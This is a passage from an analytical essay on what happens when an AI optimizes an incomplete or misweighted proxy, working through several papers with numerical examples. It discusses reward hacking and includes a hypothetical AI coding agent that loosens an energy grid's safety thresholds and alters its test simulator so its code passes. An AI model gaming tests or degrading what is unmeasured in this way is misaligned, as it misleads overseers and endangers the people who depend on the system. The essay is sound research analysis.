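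Actual Balance supports the usual complaint that optimization left people worse off, but it comes close to stating that conclusion itself. Theorem 1 already puts the omitted attributes at their floors, so once we assume that life is worse with one of them at its floor, there is almost nothing left to prove. The argument is valid, but the case against proxies then depends on whatever independent reasons there are to believe Actual Balance.

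Neth argues for Minimal Balance by analogy with bargaining. The attributes are like people dividing a fixed stock of resources, and the proxy is like the deal that is best for only some of them. A fair settlement would not leave everyone else with nothing. The analogy works if true utility resembles a fair settlement, but a sum of benefits need not resemble one. In the example where x is expensive, the sum is highest when x gets nothing.

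For Actual Balance, he appeals to the idea behind Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before learning why someone built it. The world is somewhat well-rounded, though it may be far from ideal, and things are probably the way they are for a reason. The argument is persuasive where people have put effort into maintaining an attribute, as an academic department does with the quality of its research. It is less persuasive where the omitted attribute is already in a poor state, because there is less to lose.

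Marklund and colleagues make a related assumption about the status quo. They argue informally that an untrained robot would fall over and lie there, while a robot far more capable than people, pursuing a randomly chosen objective, could make the world unrecognizable. Ordinary conditions are much better than most of what a capable optimizer could bring about. This gives Actual Balance only limited support, because designers do not choose a proxy at random. A proxy usually includes things people want, and the gains in those may outweigh the losses.

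Actual Balance is most useful when applied to a particular attribute, by asking whether any feasible improvement in the others could make up for losing it completely. People can often answer this without writing down a utility function.

### Unpleasant floors and catastrophic ones

Gains in other attributes cannot make up for the loss of an essential one. Suppose true utility in the four-attribute example is four times the fourth root of s₁s₂s₃s₄, which makes every attribute essential. The first-best is still (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20, and the start at (1, 1, 7, 7) is worth 10.58. The optimizer still ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), but that state is now worth zero. Actual Balance holds exactly as Neth words it, and utility is never negative in the feasible set, yet optimizing the proxy has eliminated all of the initial utility.

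With floors of 1 on diversity and well-being, the optimizer ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), which is worth exactly as much as the start by either the sum or the product. With floors of 3, it ends at (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3), worth 18.81 by the sum and 17.53 by the product, so people are better off than at the start by either measure. The two measures give very different results only when these attributes can fall to almost nothing.

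Real floors come from physical limits, laws and people's ability to leave. If a recommender showed everyone nearly the same kind of video, its users would be bored, but they could go elsewhere and the company could restore the variety. The floor for community well-being may be much worse, since it could include harassment or a lasting breakdown of trust, and changing the ranking would not end either. Neth's example of a department that counts papers falls somewhere in between. If none of the papers were significant, no number of them would amount to successful research, but the department could start doing better work the following year.

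Safety margins are a clear example of an attribute whose floor is catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility company that gives an AI coding agent control of an energy grid's software. The agent's objective is to minimize power outages and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This improves the measured results but removes the margin that prevents a catastrophic blackout.

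This example is hypothetical. Marklund and colleagues write that most cases in the earlier literature on reward hacking, where a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend, are benign, and that designers can usually correct an objective once they identify a particular failure. That works well for a recommender that has become monotonous, but on the grid, a blackout may be the first sign that the margin is gone.

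## Attributes that compete and attributes that help each other

The results so far concern omitted attributes that compete with the measured ones for resources, but many omitted attributes don't compete with them. Optimizing a measured attribute can protect an omitted one that helps produce it. For example, warehouse workers must be well enough to lift boxes, so a manager who cares only about shipping more boxes still has a reason to look after the workers.

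Economists would call health and output complements, a word they use in two senses. Complements in production make each other easier to produce, as some of a teacher's tasks do, and this changes what the agent does. Complements in value make each other worth more to people, which changes only how much the principal gains or loses from what the agent does. An essential attribute is the extreme case of a complement in value.

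### One bonus, two side effects

Suppose a teacher would choose one unit of effort on basic skills and one on higher-order thinking without any bonus. Moving away from those levels costs the teacher

C = ½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + k(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1)

where t₁ is effort on basic skills, t₂ is effort on higher-order thinking, and k is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how the tasks interact. The numbers here are made up, but the setting is the one Holmstrom and Milgrom use. If k is positive, extra effort on one task makes the other more tiring. If k is negative, it makes the other easier, perhaps because students who reason well learn basic skills faster.

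The school can test only basic skills, and it pays 0.6 for each unit. As before, the marginal cost of effort on each task equals the pay for it:

(t₁ − 1) + k(t₂ − 1) = 0.6

(t₂ − 1) + k(t₁ − 1) = 0

The second equation implies t₂ − 1 = −k(t₁ − 1). Substituting this into the first gives t₁ − 1 = 0.6/(1 − k²), which is 0.8 whether k is 0.5 or −0.5. Effort on basic skills therefore rises to 1.8 in both cases. Effort on higher-order thinking falls to 0.6 when k is 0.5 and rises to 1.4 when k is −0.5.

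The school can't tell which case it is in from the test results or the teacher's fatigue, because neither differs between the two cases. The cost of effort is 0.24 in both. The school would have to know something about the unmeasured task itself.

Each entry in the next table is the value of the teaching to the principal minus the teacher's cost of effort. In one column, the value of the teaching is the sum t₁ + t₂. In the other, it is 2√(t₁t₂), which equals the sum when the efforts are equal but is zero if either effort is zero, so both tasks are essential.

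| | Efforts (t₁, t₂) | Surplus, value is the sum | Surplus, both tasks essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Bonus, tasks compete (k = 0.5) | (1.8, 0.6) | 2.16 | 1.84 |
| Bonus, no interaction (k = 0) | (1.6, 1) | 2.42 | 2.35 |
| Bonus, tasks help each other (k = −0.5) | (1.8, 1.4) | 2.96 | 2.93 |

When the tasks compete, whether the bonus is a good idea depends on whether both tasks are essential. The same drop in higher-order thinking leaves a small gain of 0.16 if the school can trade one task against the other, and a loss of 0.16 if it can't. When the tasks help each other, this hardly matters, because the bonus raises effort on both.

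The best bonus changes in the same way. When the value is the sum of the two attributes, the best rate is 1 − k, which is 0.5 for competing tasks and 1.5 for tasks that help each other. The rate of 1.5 is higher than the value of the measured work alone because each unit of basic skills also brings half a unit of higher-order thinking. A bonus at that rate achieves three quarters of the gain that perfect measurement would allow, compared with one quarter for competing tasks. If the tasks compete and both are essential, the best rate is only about 0.21.

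### Paying for tasks together

A principal is worst off when tasks compete for the agent's effort but are worth more to the principal together. MacDonald and Marx (2001) study this case in *Adverse Specialization*, where the agent would rather specialize than divide effort among the tasks. They show that the best pay scheme makes the agent see the tasks as complements by paying large rewards only for success on several of them.

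Suppose an agent divides one unit of attention between two tasks, and the chance of success at each equals the share of attention it gets. If each success earns a bonus of 2, the expected bonus is 2 however the agent divides the attention. An agent who slightly prefers the first task will therefore give it all the attention, and the second will always fail. Suppose instead that the principal pays 4 if both tasks succeed and nothing otherwise. The expected bonus is then 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of attention on the first task, and is highest at an even split. If the agent's preference for the first task is worth 0.1 per unit of attention, p rises only to about 0.51.

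MacDonald and Marx find that such schemes are typically *nonmonotone*, meaning a better result on one task can lower the agent's pay. That would be hard to explain to an employee, but designers of an AI system can multiply two scores instead of adding them, and they don't have to explain the scheme to the system. The scheme stops an agent from neglecting one measured task for another, but it does nothing for an attribute that the proxy omits. *Incentives in Common Agency* describes another way to make competing tasks look complementary to an agent, using checks that principals make only under certain conditions. This method depends on the agent becoming less averse to risk as their wealth grows, which has no obvious counterpart in a machine.

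Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, analyze a firm whose manager oversees several projects, which may be substitutes or complements. They find that the manager concentrates effort too much, and that even the best incentive schemes are generally fragile, because a small change in circumstances can make effort collapse.

An example with all-or-nothing pay, simpler than Bond and Gomes's model, shows how effort could collapse. Suppose the manager earns 10 if two projects both succeed. Each project's chance of success equals the effort spent on it, from 0 to 1, and a full unit of effort costs 4.9. Full effort on both earns 10 − 9.8 = 0.2. Half effort on both succeeds only a quarter of the time and earns 2.5 − 4.9 = −2.4, so the manager puts full effort into both. If a unit of effort costs 5.1 instead, a 4% rise, full effort earns −0.2 and the manager's effort drops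 from its highest level to zero.

### When an omitted attribute is an input

Theorem 1 doesn't cover cases in which healthier workers raise output enough to offset the resources used on their health, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a state with more health and the same output always uses more resources. The assumption does allow health to reduce the resources needed for output, as long as the reduction is smaller than the resources health itself uses. This smaller benefit doesn't protect health, because the proof only requires that lowering health frees some resources, however few.

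Without the assumption, the same argument gives a different result. If lowering the omitted attribute frees resources, the optimizer lowers it and uses those resources on the proxy. If raising it frees resources, the optimizer raises it instead. When the proxy is maximized, the omitted attribute is therefore either at its floor or at a level where a small change in either direction frees no resources. At that level, the resources needed for slightly more of the attribute equal the resources saved by its contribution to the proxy. In the earlier example, the teacher's effort on higher-order thinking settled at such a level, 0.6 in one case and 1.4 in the other, where slightly more or less of it would not have made the job easier.

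Suppose a warehouse has a budget of 100 to divide between workers' health, h, and everything else, x, such as equipment and supervision. Output is h^0.2 × x^0.8, so there is no output without some spending on health. An optimizer of output spends 20 on health and 80 on everything else, which gives an output of 60.6. Producing the same output would cost about 105 if it cut health spending to 10, and about 107 if it raised health spending to 40.

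The optimizer spends on health only to raise output. If people value each unit of health for its own sake at half a unit of output, the first-best allocation spends about 43 on health, more than twice what the optimizer spends. True utility is 75.4 under the first-best allocation and 70.6 under the optimizer's. If health didn't affect output, the optimizer would spend nothing on it. The link between health and output therefore prevents the worst outcome but still leaves a shortfall, whose size depends on how much people value health beyond its effect on output.

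Customer trust works in a similar way for a business that depends on repeat sales, but more slowly. A seller who misleads a customer today may lose that customer next year. Trust therefore contributes to a proxy that counts sales over several years, and the optimizer will maintain some of it. If the proxy counts only this quarter's sales, it leaves out most of trust's contribution, and trust competes with sales again.

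### Links between the outputs of AI systems

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tasks interact through the agent's fatigue. An AI system's outputs can be linked for other reasons, such as patterns in what the system has learned. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study designers who query several copies of one model and combine the answers. Each copy maximizes a reward, subject to a limit on total output and constraints that tie some kinds of output to others. The designer can reward only broader features that several kinds of output contribute to.

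One example has two undesirable outputs and one desirable output. Each undesirable output adds 1 per unit to its own feature, while the desirable output adds 0.2 per unit to both features. However the designer weights the features, at least one undesirable output earns more reward per unit than the desirable one, so the model produces nothing desirable. This changes if the total undesirable output can't exceed the desirable output. If total output is capped at 2 and the designer rewards only the first feature, the model can earn 1.2 by producing one unit of the first undesirable output and one of the desirable output, compared with 0.4 for two units of the desirable output. The model produces the desirable output because it needs it to produce the undesirable one, much as the warehouse needs healthy workers.

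The designer can then remove the undesirable output by using a second copy, rewarded for the second feature. This copy produces one unit of the second undesirable output and one unit of the desirable output. The two answers share only the desirable output, so the designer keeps what they have in common.

Links can also work against the designer. In another of their examples, the model can't produce the desirable output without producing at least as much of the undesirable ones. They relate this to evidence that models that refuse more toxic requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. Comparing two copies helps here too, because each copy can satisfy the constraint with a different undesirable output. The comparison removes both, leaving a result that no single copy could have produced.

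Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan looked for such links in a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. They asked it for lists of research papers and had it judge from the titles which topics each list covered. Blockchain papers tend to involve either cryptography or distributed systems, so it is hard to get a list about blockchain alone. They asked one copy for papers on blockchain or cryptography but not distributed systems, and another for papers on blockchain or distributed systems but not cryptography, then kept the papers that appeared on both lists. The model judged 22% of these papers to be about distributed systems, compared with 39% for the closest list that a single prompt could produce. It judged 67% of the papers to be about blockchain in both cases.

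The link weakened but did not disappear. This was a toy task, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference between the two lists was wide, from 0.07 to 0.39. They also repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.4, and found similar effects in almost all variations.

### Do helpful links survive strong optimization?

When an omitted attribute helps the objective, more optimization alone doesn't make the optimizer neglect it. With a budget of 1,000 instead of 100, the warehouse optimizer would spend 200 on health. A capable optimizer may even protect health better than a manager who overlooks its effect on output. The optimizer stops protecting health when it finds another way to get the same benefit to output with less of the budget.

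Suppose the warehouse can hire temporary staff to cover for sick workers, and each unit spent on cover raises output as much as 1.1 units spent on health. The optimizer then moves all 20 units from health to cover.

| | Spending on health | Output | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 42.6 | 54.1 | 75.4 |
| Optimizer, no cover available | 20 | 60.6 | 70.6 |
| Optimizer, cover available | 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 |

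Output rises by 2%, and health drops to its floor. If cover had been slightly less useful than health per unit of spending, nothing would have changed, so the workers would have had no warning of the drop. The first-best is the same with or without cover, because people who value health for its own sake would not give it up for so small a saving. A manager content with 98% of the best possible output might never have made the switch, but an optimizer that pursues every gain will make it, as in Theorem 1.

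This drop is so abrupt because cover is a perfect substitute for health. If each did something the other could not, the optimizer would keep some of both. For example, if output were h^0.1 × z^0.1 × x^0.8, where z is spending on cover, the optimizer would spend 10 on health however cheap cover became. An omitted attribute is therefore safe if it is essential in production, but an attribute that is essential to people may not be. For example, community well-being may be essential to people while a platform's revenue barely depends on it.

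The comparison of two AI answers shows how a substitute can undo a link between attributes. In the blockchain case, the trick worked because a blockchain paper could draw on either of two topics, and each copy used a different one. The same trick could remove something valuable. Suppose a model can't write a persuasive sales message without including either accurate information or an honest account of the drawbacks. If one copy includes only the first and another includes only the second, both messages are persuasive, but they share neither of those attributes. If accurate information were the only way to be persuasive, every copy would include it, so it would be part of what they had in common.

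Links that come from a model's limitations may also disappear as models improve. In Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan's first example, the good output makes up half the total only because the model can't produce the bad outputs alone. A more capable model that could do so would produce nothing good under the same reward. A designer who had never noticed the link would see the reward go up and have no reason to suspect a problem.

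Tampering with a measure is a substitute for every input that raises it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for activities that raise a measure without doing what the principal wants, and they mention the manipulation of accounting figures. Students' curiosity may well improve their test scores, which would give a school that cares only about scores a reason to encourage it. The teacher in Greenville who passed on the answers had no such reason, since leaked answers work equally well for students who aren't curious. How well a helpful link protects an omitted attribute therefore depends partly on how hard it is to fake the measured result, which the AI agent in the energy-grid example did by altering its own simulator.

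New customers are a more ordinary substitute for the trust of existing ones. A seller with few potential customers has to keep the ones it has. But when a seller can reach a new person for less than it costs to treat an existing customer well, maintaining trust is no longer profitable, even if the proxy counts sales over many years.

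## Objectives that include every attribute with the wrong weights

Leaving an attribute out of a proxy amounts to giving it a weight of zero. A proxy can also include every attribute people care about but give some of them the wrong weights, as when a platform counts community well-being at a tenth of its value.

Suppose the proxy in the four-attribute example is a weighted sum, v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + v₃s₃ + v₄s₄. The optimizer ends with each attribute in proportion to its weight, sᵢ = 10vᵢ/|v|, where |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. True utility is then 20 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the proxy's weights and the true weights, (1, 1, 1, 1). In the next table, revenue and engagement quality have a weight of 1, and diversity and well-being have a lower weight.

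| Weight on diversity and well-being | Final level of each | True utility | Loss against the first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 14.28 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 15.48 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 1.71 | 17.15 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 18.97 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 4.24 | 19.80 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 0% |

A proxy that gives two attributes half their proper weight loses only 5% of the attainable utility, while one that gives them a weight of 0.01 does barely better than one that omits them. Wrong weights cause larger losses when the attributes are essential. If true utility is four times the fourth root of the attributes' product, giving the two attributes half weight loses 11% of the attainable utility, and giving them zero weight loses all of it.

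### When a small error changes everything

The losses in the table shrink smoothly because the budget is spherical, so the best point moves continuously as the weights change. In a feasible set with flat sides and sharp corners, the best point can jump from one corner to another.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which a system moves between an everyday state, an intermediate state and a goal state. Time in the everyday state is worth nothing, the intermediate state is worth −1 per period, and the goal state is worth a large amount but sends the system back to the everyday state. The attributes are the shares of time the system spends in each state.

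Suppose the goal is worth 200, the intermediate step is worth −1, and the system needs 100 periods on average to leave the everyday state. A full cycle then takes 102 periods and earns 199, or 1.95 per period. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it values the intermediate step at 10, because the people who set it approve of progress toward the goal. Under the proxy, the cycle earns 2.06 per period and waiting at the intermediate step earns 10 per period. The optimizer therefore waits there forever, at a true value of −1 per period, the lowest that any behavior can produce.

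The proxy's weights are about three degrees away from the true ones, and in the four-attribute example an error of that size reduces the value achieved by about 0.1% of the first-best.

Van Roy reports a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on people's choices between clips of play stalled at the top of the ladder. People had presumably preferred the clips that showed progress, and the learned reward assigned value to that progress in itself.

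Approximately correct weights do guarantee something. Let u be the true weights, û the proxy's, x\* the best feasible state and x̂ the state the optimizer chooses. Since x̂ scores at least as well as x\* by the proxy, the loss satisfies

u·x\* − u·x̂ ≤ (u − û)·(x\* − x̂) ≤ |u − û| × |x\* − x̂|

The loss can't exceed the error in the weights multiplied by the distance between the two states. In Van Roy's example, this limit is about 15 and the actual loss is 2.95. The actual loss is small compared with a goal worth 200, but larger than the 1.95 per period the system could have earned.

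The limit on the loss holds for any feasible set, so a close approximation of people's weights can still be used when the options change. A limit shown for only one feasible set may not hold for another. This is a reason to learn the weights instead of only finding a policy that suits the current options. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) learns the weights for transplant policy.

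That advantage depends on reapplying the weights to each new set of options. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues that training a language model on human preferences fixes one weighting of several criteria in the model. This makes the model less useful when priorities change, and can amplify an error in the learned reward. The alternative is to leave the model general and apply the weights afterwards, for example by generating several answers and selecting among them. Gans notes an exception for people who lack the time or skill to use a more general tool well.

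### The worst proxy that counts everything

Cross and colleagues prove how bad the result can be when a proxy rewards every attribute. Their *optimizer* moves probability toward states that score higher on its target, and they require the target's expected value to approach its supremum. The second condition follows from the first when the target is bounded. Otherwise, an optimizer could put nearly all the probability on high-scoring states and a tiny probability on states that score so low that the expected value never approaches the supremum.

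A proxy is *η-catastrophic* only if expected true utility ends up at η or below for every starting distribution and every optimizer. For example, if a proxy stops rewarding revenue and engagement quality above 6, some optimizers end at a true utility of 12 and others at 19.48, so the proxy is η-catastrophic only if η is at least 19.48.

A *tradeoff proxy* is a continuous function that strictly increases with every attribute people care about. It can differ from true utility only in how it trades attributes against each other. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. By Theorem 6.1, if the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. The worst outcome a tradeoff proxy can guarantee is therefore the worst point on the frontier.

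A state that maximizes an increasing function must lie on the frontier, since otherwise some feasible state would have more of one attribute and no less of the others, and would score higher. For the converse, Cross and colleagues take any state on the frontier and construct an increasing function that has its only maximum over the feasible set there. Every other state with at least as much of each attribute lies outside the feasible set, so a level surface of the function can touch the set at that state alone.

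In the four-attribute example, the worst frontier state is (10, 0, 0, 0), or any other state that puts the whole budget into one attribute. Its true utility is 10, half the first-best and no better than a proxy that counts only revenue. A weighted sum with positive weights can't quite get there, although weights of 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 end at 10.30. The following proxy does reach it:

s₁ + 0.04(s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

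This proxy rises with diversity, but raising diversity from 0 to 1 adds only 0.04 to the score and lowers revenue by 0.05, so the optimizer never makes that trade. If true utility is the product-based function, in which every attribute is essential, the final state has zero utility.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals. It has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and its training ensures that its objective rises with both. Some such objectives still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

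How much the weights matter again depends on the feasible set. If each attribute had its own budget, the frontier would be a single state and every tradeoff proxy would lead to it. At the other extreme, a proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state is on the frontier. Cross and colleagues think neither kind of feasible set is natural. In the four-attribute example, the worst feasible state is (0, 0, 0, 0), and no tradeoff proxy leads there.

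The theorem does not show that bad weights are likely. If designers picked positive weights at random, with every direction equally probable, the average true utility in the four-attribute example would be 16.98, a loss of 15%. Designers who know something about what people want should do better, but the average for random weights would be worse on a feasible set with sharp corners.

Testing an agent's values on sample states has a similar weakness. In a railway example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches, and people rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a crash. An agent that rates the first three settings as people do but rates the crash at 1 disagrees with them about only one state, yet it causes the crash.

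Theorem 5.1 extends this to continuous worlds. Suppose training guarantees that the agent's valuation of a randomly sampled state differs from people's by more than α with probability below β. However small α and β are, some proxy meets this guarantee even though optimizing it drives human value to its minimum. The proof constructs such a proxy by taking the human value function and adding, at the worst state, a spike so narrow that sampling almost never lands on it.

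Cross and colleagues concede that this function is not natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Machine-learning systems do seem to favor simple functions, but we can't tell from that alone how likely the harmful ones are, because which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

### An agent that keeps some weight on what nobody measures

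A proxy can also give an attribute no weight while the agent's behavior still protects it to some degree, perhaps because of earlier training. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this residual weight. They claim to show that any optimized AI agent will neglect whatever its evaluation does not cover, starting from five axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny:

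1. The quality of the agent's work has N attributes, where N is at least 2.
2. The evaluation reports only K numbers, where K is less than N.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources.
5. When an agent can combine tools, the number of attributes grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

The agent divides a budget of effort among the attributes, and each extra unit of effort on an attribute adds less to it than the last. True utility is a sum in which attribute i has weight wᵢ. (With a budget of 100 and attributes equal to the square root of effort, this is the four-attribute example.) The agent then behaves as if it were maximizing a sum with these *effective weights*:

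measured attributes: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unmeasured attributes: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the weight that the evaluation gives to attribute i. The *alignment gap*, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and describes how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's own goals, drives the agent's behavior. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation.

If λ is 0.5 and all the true and reward weights are 1, revenue and engagement quality have an effective weight of 1, and diversity and well-being have 0.5. The agent ends at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16), where the true utility is 18.97, as shown in the first table. The residual weight reduces the loss from 29% to about 5%.

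By Proposition 1, unmeasured attributes get no more effort than in the first-best, and the agent's allocation differs from the first-best and yields lower true utility. The reasoning is similar to Holmstrom and Milgrom's. Evaluation raises the effective weight of measured attributes relative to their true weight but doesn't raise the weight of the others, so effort moves toward what is measured.

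The conclusion does not follow from the axioms alone. The proof also assumes, in the effective weights, that the evaluation rewards K attributes and ignores the rest. Axiom 2 does not restrict how the evaluation combines the attributes, so it allows a single score equal to true utility. In the four-attribute example, an agent that maximizes the score s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ reaches the first-best, even though the score compresses four numbers into one. Losing information about the separate attributes does no harm if the score ranks the states correctly, although Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score leaves nearly all of the quality space uncontrolled.

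The second and third parts of Proposition 1 also fail if the first unit of effort on a neglected attribute isn't productive enough. When the first-best allocation already puts the whole budget into the one measured attribute, the agent chooses the same allocation and no value is lost.

Even when the proposition holds, the loss can be small. With λ at 0.5, cutting the reward weight on revenue and quality from 1 to 0.1 raises true utility from 18.97 to 19.98. An agent with a residual weight balances it against the reward, so weaker incentives help here, as they do with people. Taken literally, the model implies that designers should not reward the agent at all, because its own weights are already in the right proportions. In practice, an agent presumably gets those weights from training, which the model leaves out.

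### Testing the distortion index

Wang and Huang's *distortion index* for an attribute is its effective weight divided by its true weight. It equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured attribute and is higher for measured ones. They propose that designers calculate it before deployment, finding the reward weights by examining the reward model and estimating the true weights from experts or users. For example, if raters often can't tell a pleasing falsehood from an unwelcome truth, the reward overweights user satisfaction, and the index would predict flattery.

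Corollary 1 turns the index into predictions for the case where effort is equally productive on all attributes. Three of its four parts are wrong as stated:

- **Part (a)** states that an attribute with a higher index gets more effort. Suppose λ is 0.5, a measured attribute has true and reward weights of 1, and an unmeasured one has a true weight of 4. Their indices are 1 and 0.5, but their effective weights are 1 and 2. With square-root production, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the unmeasured attribute gets four times as much.
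- **Part (b)** states that a measured attribute gets more than its first-best effort if its index is above 1. Take three attributes with true weights of 1, reward weights of 1.1 and 3 on two of them, and λ at 0.5. The first has an index of 1.05 but gets 21% of the effort, compared with 33% in the first-best.
- **Part (c)** states that a measured attribute gets too little effort if its index is below 1. With two attributes, true weights of 1, λ at 0.5 and a reward weight of 0.9 on the measured one, its index is 0.95. It gets 78% of the effort, compared with a first-best of 50%.

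All of these errors come from treating the index as an absolute measure. An attribute gets more than its first-best effort when its index is above a threshold that depends on all the other indices. In the last example the threshold is about 0.76, so 0.95 is above it and 0.5 is below it, as expected. Part (d), which puts the unmeasured attributes at the bottom, is correct if it refers to effort relative to the first-best. The index is therefore still useful for ranking attributes by how much effort they will gain or lose, if someone can estimate the true weights. Designers can't use it to detect an attribute that is missing from their list.

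### More tools, more to check

Wang and Huang then apply the model to agents that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. Each tool adds at least one attribute, such as how well the agent uses it, and each interacting pair adds at least one more, such as whether one tool's output suits the other. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 attributes, 100 bring 5,050, and 1,000 bring 500,500. If evaluators could check five attributes per tool, they would cover about 91% of these attributes with 10 tools, 10% with 100 and 1% with 1,000.

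According to the first two parts of Proposition 2, coverage falls toward zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This follows from the assumptions, but coverage counts every attribute equally. If only a few combinations of tools matter much, evaluators could concentrate on those.

According to part (c), the harm eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. The proof relies on harm increasing as coverage falls and cites Proposition 1 for this, but Proposition 1 establishes only that there is some harm at each level of coverage, not how the levels compare. The next table uses square-root production, true weights of 1, and λ = 0.5 where there is a residual weight. Losses are shares of first-best utility.

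| Share of attributes measured | Reward weight of 1 on each measured attribute | Same total reward, spread over fewer attributes | No residual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5.1% | 10.6% | 29.3% |
| 1/3 | 5.7% | 18.4% | 42.3% |
| 1/10 | 3.5% | 44.5% | 68.4% |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 80.3% | 90.0% |

In the first column of losses, the harm peaks when a third of the attributes are measured and falls toward zero as coverage shrinks further, because the agent then mostly follows its residual weights, which are in the right proportions. Extending coverage from 1% to 10% of the attributes would increase the harm. Wang and Huang's claim holds in the other two columns, where either the reward on the remaining measured attributes grows as coverage falls or the agent has no residual weight. Whether more tools make an agent more harmful therefore depends on how strongly its designers reward the few attributes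 they can check.

Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model more tools and tracking the quality of the aspects of its work that nobody evaluates, but they do not report doing so. They also conjecture, without proving it, that beyond some level of capability an agent will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, so a more capable agent could leave its principal worse off.

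### How much information a safe objective needs

Proving that bad proxies exist does not show whether a typical proxy is bad. Marklund and colleagues address this question by treating people's preferences, the proxy and the environment as random. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain for a fully capable agent to avoid catastrophe on average.

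Their agent learns exactly how its environment works and then chooses the behavior with the highest expected proxy reward. The safety threshold, V, lies between two baselines. The higher one is what people get from a system that knows nothing about the environment or their preferences, which is roughly life before deployment. The lower one comes from a capable agent that optimizes an unrelated objective. If the agent performs at V or better, Theorem 1 requires that

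information in the proxy ≥ D/p

where D measures how far V lies above the lower baseline. (It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it adds a margin for how variable the lower baseline is.) The number p is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face.

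Dividing by p matters because designers specify the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If they identify only one good outcome, the agent may be unable to reach it. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designers need to identify about a million good ones.

The limit depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. If V is 0.5 and the lower baseline with its margin is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. With p at one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues informally suggest that specifying each outcome would take terabytes and that there are perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, which would make the total infeasible.

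Theorem 1 also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so the agent can't infer anything about one outcome's value from another's. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that p would stay about as small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

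The models based on attributes make nearly the opposite assumption. In the four-attribute example, four weights determine the value of every state, and specifying each weight with ten bits would bring an optimizer very close to the first-best. Real preferences probably have much more structure than Marklund and colleagues assume, but less than a short list of weights implies. The two approaches differ mainly in how far they assume a person's judgment of one situation carries over to the next, and neither paper measures that.

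A proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. Theorem 3 applies when some of the best uninformed behaviors turn out better than others. Under this condition, for any limit on information above zero, there is a proxy within that limit and a degree of optimization at which the agent makes things better than they were before deployment. The theorem does not identify that degree, so designers would have to work out how hard the agent should optimize.

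## Changing the proxy, freezing the rest, or stopping

In the basic model, the designers choose a proxy once and do not intervene afterward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out what happens if the designers can keep the omitted attributes fixed, revise the proxy as the world changes, or switch the optimizer off.

### Keeping the omitted attributes fixed

Suppose the optimizer must leave every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy is the true utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at those values. The two functions can differ only if an omitted attribute changes, so they are equal in every state the optimizer can reach, and any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2.

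The benefit of freezing the omitted attributes depends on where they start. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of budget, and the other 2 are already split optimally between revenue and engagement quality. The optimizer therefore can't improve anything, and true utility stays at 16, compared with the 14.14 it would reach without the freeze. From (1, 1, 5, 5), the optimizer uses the spare budget to raise revenue and quality to 5 each, which is the first-best outcome.

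The designers must also know what to keep fixed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the set of relevant attributes to be large and unknown. Researchers have therefore tried to limit an AI system's effect on the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite one such proposal, by Armstrong and Levinstein, which heavily penalizes a system for making the world differ from how it would have been without that system. This requires no list of attributes, but it penalizes welcome changes along with harmful ones.

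### Revising the proxy

In the interactive version of the model, the designers look at the state of the world at regular intervals. Each time, they can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimizer off.

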